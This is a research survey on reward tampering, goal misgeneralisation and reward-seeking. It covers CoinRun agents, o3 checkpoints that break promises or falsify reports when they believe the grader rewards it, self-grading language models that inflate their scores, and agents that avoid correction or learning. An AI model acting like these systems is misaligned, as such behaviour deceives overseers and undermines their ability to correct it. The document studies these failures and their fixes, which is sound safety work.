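Turner argues that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. If so, a neural network could perform well without forming any hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but not for agents that have to work out their task as they go. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it has to learn from the score what each game requires. So it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at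 getting reward without trying to get it.

Turner's comparison with evolution seems to be a counterexample, since people care about much besides reproduction. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to situations that have occurred, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations, including ones with sperm banks, before they arose.

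These replies are about what better training methods would produce, and they assume the agent keeps receiving reward while it acts. An agent that gets no more reward after training can't run Cohen's experiment, and what it pursues depends on how training shaped it.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents of this kind in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The reward was always correct, but it was equally consistent with the goals "get the coin" and "get to the end".

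Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it much less often, and a larger share helped more. That 2 per cent amounted to 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, whereas a Bayesian learner that considered only the two goals would have needed one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level.

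Another remedy, besides adding training levels, is to let the agent keep learning in the test levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that did this without any information about reward and learned to go for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues compare their result with IRL, and in particular with what Amin and Singh call experimental ambiguity, which a new environment can remove. In CoinRun's original levels the coin was always at the end, so the agent's rewards didn't show which of the two mattered. For the same reason, someone who watched the trained agent on those levels couldn't have told from its behaviour which one it had learned to pursue. An IRL observer who decided on the coin would have predicted the agent's moves correctly until someone moved the coin.

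Moving the coin left it unclear whether the agents were heading for the end wall or just heading right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The network's actions suggested that the goal was to move right, while its estimates suggested that the goal was to reach the wall. An observer who assumed that a single reward lay behind both would have been wrong.

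In another of their games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Marklund and colleagues describe this error, in which a learner comes to treat a means as an end.

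More varied levels can separate the coin from the end of the level, because a designer can put them in different places. But the ambiguity between the message (the reward) and its referent (the coin) remains however varied the training is, because removing it would require a level where touching the coin gave no reward, or where something else gave a reward of 10, and in such a level the signal would be false.

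### What reward-trained language models pursue

Unlike the CoinRun agents, a language model may know a lot about how people train and grade language models. It could learn to do the task, to please the grader, or to repeat habits that happened to earn reward. These lead to the same answers on most training problems, so an experiment to distinguish them has to use problems where the answers differ.

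In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer a question or summarise a news article and then score their own answer from 0 to 1. Some copies received this score as their reward. Others also scored themselves, but their reward came from an external measure of accuracy. When Llama wrote summaries and its own scores were the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

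The comparison shows that control over the reward inflated the scores more, since the instructions were otherwise the same. On summaries, the average score exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when it determined the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. But the design can't show that the models were pursuing reward, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward and would make high scores more common even in a model with no notion of reward. To test whether the models were pursuing reward or had only learned a habit of giving high scores, one could tell the trained models that low scores now earned the reward and see which scores they gave.

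A model's written reasoning sometimes provides more direct evidence. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training continued, in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. But a model can think about a grader without acting to satisfy it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separates the two by having another model read the reasoning and record whether it mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason for answering, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test.

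This works only when the model writes its reasons down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that in tests of reward-seeking, two checkpoints of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so they must sometimes have acted without stating the reason. The paper also cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. This shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour, which a transcript alone can't establish.

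The most informative design is the one behind the o3 results described earlier. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain it in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They changed the models' beliefs with synthetic documents rather than prompts because a model might think the same information in a prompt was a trap. The documents never described how AI models behave, since a model might have just imitated the description.

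A model that learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python, may start using them to please the grader, or because it has inferred that users like them too. Changing one belief was not enough to tell these motives apart. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and switched to comprehensions.

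Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of each model. In one, the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ and another party $D$, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. In the other copy the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

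In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can't complete its programming task without that tool. The table shows how often two checkpoints of o3 broke the promise. In each case, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
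|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A model that cared only about finishing the task, or one with a fixed habit of breaking promises, would have broken its promise equally often in both columns. A model that followed the developer would have shown a negative gap. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

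The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. The researchers suspect that the training didn't fully work, because the model already favoured the grader beforehand. If so, the method was right and the model was mislabelled, but the test can't distinguish this from an error in the method.

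The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they may not apply to the released model. Production o3 scored lower than two of the checkpoints in tests discussed under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, and a commenter concluded that this was probably due to safety training in between.

Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training. It also can't separate the grader's approval from the score, because the grader in the documents gives higher scores to whatever it prefers. A test that separates the two would need a model to believe that the grader liked an answer but the system recorded a low score for it.

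## When the learner can influence its own evidence

In standard IRL, the observer only watches. Amin and Singh's experimenter also chooses the environments, but gains nothing if the agent turns out to have one reward function instead of another. A learner that acts while it infers can gain from what it infers, because its actions affect the evidence and it judges their results by whichever utility that evidence supports. It can do well by satisfying the true utility, or by steering the evidence towards a utility that is easier to satisfy.

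### Why an unconstrained learner maximises reward

Without further constraints, Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learner values every action exactly as a reward maximiser does. With $B$ for its predictions and $C$ for its beliefs about the utility, the value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, \underbrace{\sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)}_{=\,r}.$$

The last sum equals $r$ because every candidate consistent with a reward of $r$ assigns the state a utility of $r$, so $V(a)$ is the expected reward. This holds only if every reward the agent expects is consistent with at least one candidate.

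In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program can stay in a neutral position or lose. The true utility is 0 for the neutral position and −1 for a loss. A rival candidate also assigns 0 to the neutral position but assigns 1 to a loss, so it favours losing. The program correctly gives the true utility the higher prior, 2/3 against 1/3, but it can also set its reward sensor to any value.

Suppose it loses and fixes the sensor at 1. Only the rival candidate gives a loss a utility of 1, so the rival's posterior is

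$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac23 \times 0 + \tfrac13 \times 1} = 1,$$

and the plan is worth 1. Staying in the neutral position is worth 0 under both candidates, so the program loses on purpose. Fixing the sensor at 1 in the neutral position wouldn't work, because neither candidate gives that position a utility of 1 and the posterior is undefined. The program has to lose for the false reading to have an explanation.

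The program can predict that the sensor will read 1 whatever the true utility is, so the reading shouldn't count as evidence. It counts only because the observation model treats every reading as accurate. A model of how the sensor behaves in each state would fix this, and the agent could then maximise the expected true reward directly. But to write such a model, a designer would have to recognise a tampered sensor in the agent's own representation of the world, which Everitt and Hutter expect to be too hard in most cases. They add that agents that learn from a person's actions have the same problem, since they could falsify their record of what that person did.

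### Keeping beliefs fixed on average

Everitt and Hutter's remedy compares the agent's prediction of each reward, $B(r \mid s)$, with $C(r \mid s)$, the total prior probability of the candidates that give $s$ a utility of $r$. The two agree where the sensor works, and usually differ where the agent has tampered with it. The agent may take an action only if they agree in every state that the action could lead to:

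$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \implies B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every } r.$$

The designer never has to list the actions that count as tampering. Under any action that passes this test, the agent's expected belief in each candidate stays where it was:

$$\sum_r C(u \mid s,r)\,B(r \mid s) = \sum_r C(u \mid s,r)\,C(r \mid s) = \sum_r C(u,r \mid s) = C(u).$$

The first step uses the test to replace $B$ with $C$. The product is then the joint probability of $u$ and $r$, and summing it over all rewards leaves the prior probability of $u$, which doesn't depend on the state. The agent can still update its belief about $u$ when it sees the actual reward, but it can't plan to shift that belief in a chosen direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't affect your belief that there is milk inside, though seeing milk should.

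Substituting this result into the value of an action gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

which no longer contains the reward signal. In the chess example, the candidates predict a reward of −1 for losing with probability 2/3 and a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. A sensor fixed at 1 doesn't match, so the program can't choose that plan. Losing with a working sensor passes the test but is worth $\tfrac23 \times (-1) + \tfrac13 \times 1 = -\tfrac13$. Staying in the neutral position is worth 0, so the program stays.

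A broken sensor can pass the test. In the neutral position a working sensor always reads 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes, and so does one that swaps 1 and −1. Everitt and Hutter describe both faults as consistent in general, but by their own definition both fail in the losing position. There the stuck sensor never gives the predicted 1 or −1, and the swapped one gives 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. If the candidates were equally likely, the swapped sensor would pass there too, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter rely on the agent having nothing to gain from such faults, and assume that sensors seldom break by accident.

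The experiment on recovering a prior from two trusted states also tested this constraint. Its 20 states combined five situations with four kinds of sensor. One sensor worked, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always read −3 and one always read 3. The agents could go straight to any state. A reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, only states with a working sensor passed the constrained agent's test. States with reversed sensors usually failed because the prior wasn't symmetrical.

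These results cover only a single step. They require a consistent prior, some trusted states to recover it from, and at least one action that passes the test. The test also does not help if a candidate assigns value to the sensor's reading itself, like the hypothesis that only the camera matters, so the designer has to exclude such candidates or give them a very low prior.

Extending the idea to many steps isn't straightforward. If the agent maximises expected utility under its current beliefs and updates those beliefs after each reward, it will pursue a slightly different utility at each step. Judged by its current beliefs, its later actions would be better if it learned nothing in between. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent would try to avoid learning, and might even remove its own ability to learn.

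### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn and act over many steps. They define a learning process as a rule $P(R \mid h)$, which gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function that it will end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ determines the probability of each reward function, so that learning about the reward is just learning about the environment:

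$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who adopts whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. Banking is worth 10 to someone with the banker's reward function, and medicine is worth 1 to someone with the doctor's. What kind of process this is depends on what the child believes about her parents:

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
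|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | Not riggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents' answers are independent, neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", so the child can't shift the average answer by choosing whom to ask. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will then become certain that banking is right if she asks her mother, or that medicine is right if she asks her father. No fact about the world could make both conclusions correct, so her choice of parent partly determines her objective.

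In the riggable case, the child may knowingly give up reward. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child can then expect $10 - 1 = 9$ from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father, so the child asks the mother. But the banker's reward function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's gives 0 and 1, so asking the father is better by 1 whichever function is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty in this way.

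An agent can still manipulate what it learns when the learning process isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. White and black each still have a 1/2 chance of being the rewarded side, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Everitt and Hutter's constraint also fixes only average beliefs, so it might not prevent this kind of reversal in longer tasks.

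Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough set of possible environments, any process that isn't riggable leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. But the equivalent process can have strange objectives. For the child with independent parents, if both parents say "banker", one such process would have her maximise 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's, which neither parent recommended.

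They also trained agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The correct career was the one the mother would name. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother before collecting the money, for a return of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have returned 9.9, but the learning process treated banking as certain only after the agent had asked. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent asked neither, kept its beliefs at one half each and took the money. It valued this plan at 4.9, but the true return was −0.1, and fetching the stethoscope would have returned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but got 2.45 on average, because his answer was wrong half the time.

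A counterfactual can make any process uninfluenceable. An agent that maximises whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. If it maximises what they would have written had nobody switched it on, a forged note tells it nothing. Formally, the designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$ and sets

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

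On the grid, the default policy was to go straight to the mother, so the agent tried to do what she would say. It no longer avoided asking or made pointless trips. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

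### Judging plans by the present reward function

Another way to remove the incentive to tamper is to have the agent judge all its plans by the reward function it has now, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how this affects learning. Let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at time $t$. At time $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the sum on the left, and their agent maximises the one on the right:

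$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \Theta_k).$$

Changing the later settings can directly raise the left-hand sum, but it can affect the right-hand sum only by changing what the agent does later.

In their example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, but the reward function starts out the wrong way round. It becomes correct if the robot passes the user, and the robot can also step on switches that change it. The best policy depends on the design:

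| Design | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets the reward for both objects to +1 and collects both |
| Present reward function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Present reward function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| Learner of the intended reward | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

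A robot that takes into account later changes to its reward function predicts that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, so it has a reason to avoid correction. A robot that ignores those changes plans as if it would always follow its present reward function. It has no reason to resist or seek correction, so it learns the right reward only if the user happens to reach it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

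A robot that learns the intended reward does seek information, if it uses its data only as evidence about that reward. This is usually welcome, but the robot might interrogate the user by force to learn faster. It may also ignore a genuine correction if its observation model wrongly treats the correction as uninformative. The designer has to supply that model, because the intended reward never appears in the data the robot would need to learn it from. A softmax model of the user, for instance, doesn't describe data the robot has tampered with. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the robot learn the intended reward but ignore possible changes to the learning process. The user can then replace that process without resistance if it goes wrong.

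These guarantees assume that the reward function affects the world only through the robot's actions. If others could read the function, the robot might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. Using the present reward function also doesn't protect its input. In another version of the example, the robot can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and an intact reward function then counts the pictures. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the latest image. A robot that remembers taping up the pictures doesn't believe it has collected any diamonds, but this helps only if the reward function interprets the robot's beliefs correctly.

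### Screening rewards before learning from them

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a working filter for neural networks. Their agent first learns to predict rewards from data that contain no tampering. When it later receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, it runs a check:

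1. Make two copies of the agent and train both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. Simulate the behaviour of each copy and score it with the agent's present estimates of reward and value.
3. Keep the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In one test, the agent's task is to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom of the grid gives a false reward of 5. A copy of the agent trained on that reward returns to collect more and pushes the box down. This scores badly by the agent's current standards, so the agent discards the experience. Comparing the policy before and after a single training step didn't work reliably, because the policy starts to change only once the value estimates already favour the new behaviour.

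Accurate estimates limit how much harm the agent can accept. If each estimated return is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the copy trained on an accepted experience can be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the other. This worst case requires both errors to have size $\varepsilon$ and opposite signs.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. Ordinary agents exploited the false rewards. The filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, although training on the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The filter made no difference in the box task without prior training on clean data.

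Another comparison suggests that the clean data accounted for much of the agents' success. Agents that froze their reward predictions after the initial training and used no filter matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in a task where a supervisor was sometimes absent, nine of ten runs with frozen predictions did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward, while the filtered agents still did well. In a task about watering tomatoes, where a bucket made every tomato look watered, the filter worked only because the researchers supplied a simulation that tracked the tomatoes' actual state.

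The filter protects whatever the agent already values, including things it values by mistake. Opryshko and colleagues note that it wouldn't reject an exploit that the reward predictions already favoured, such as collecting boosts in a boat race instead of finishing. By the same logic, a robot that wrongly valued rocks would probably discard the rewards that could have taught it to collect diamonds.

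### Rewards that agents can give themselves

A language model whose reward is the score it gives its own answer has complete control over the signal. Africa and Ting prove that tampering is the best policy when a tampering action is always available and always gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest work gives at most $r$ per step. Tampering is then better by at least $1-r$ at any discount factor. Honest work loses at least that much immediately and can't make it up later, because a tamperer already gets the maximum reward at every later step.

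Their models, each trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples, came closest to this on news summaries, where nearly all of the reward was unearned. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, their scores exceeded their accuracy by only about 0.20. On single-digit sums, Mistral inflated its scores but still got about 75 per cent right. A model that answers every sum correctly can accurately give itself a score of 1, so models gain less from tampering on tasks they can master.

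Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward for which abandoning the task is never the best policy. In a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. It also has three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors, which grow over time. If $D_t$ is the sum of the squares of the needs at time $t$, the agent gets an extra reward of $D_t - D_{t+1}$ at each step. This has the form of potential shaping without a discount, so over an episode of $T$ steps it adds up to

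$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0.$$

Each need starts at 0.5, so $D_0 = 0.75$, and the agent can't get more than that from satisfying its needs, however it does so. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. On the same 80 random seeds, agents without this action learned the task in 71 cases and agents with it in 2. In a second environment, success fell from 20 out of 20 to none.

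An episode that doesn't reach the goal can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first environment and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The agents therefore had an incentive to do the task, but they failed to learn it. Their behaviour stayed close to random, which was enough to earn 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from satisfying their needs. When the needs grew slowly, the agents even used the reset less often than they would have by choosing at random. Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards for relief made it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this.

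Charging for each reset brought the task back:

| Cost per reset | Runs that learned the task | Share of steps spent resetting (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | – |

With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 runs succeeded. The extra reward therefore helped a great deal when the agent had to earn it, but was worse than no extra reward when the agent could supply it for free. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse with extra rewards found by an automated search. Adding a free reset action cut successful runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with the reset action also did worse on average than agents trained on the task reward alone, although that comparison used different random seeds.
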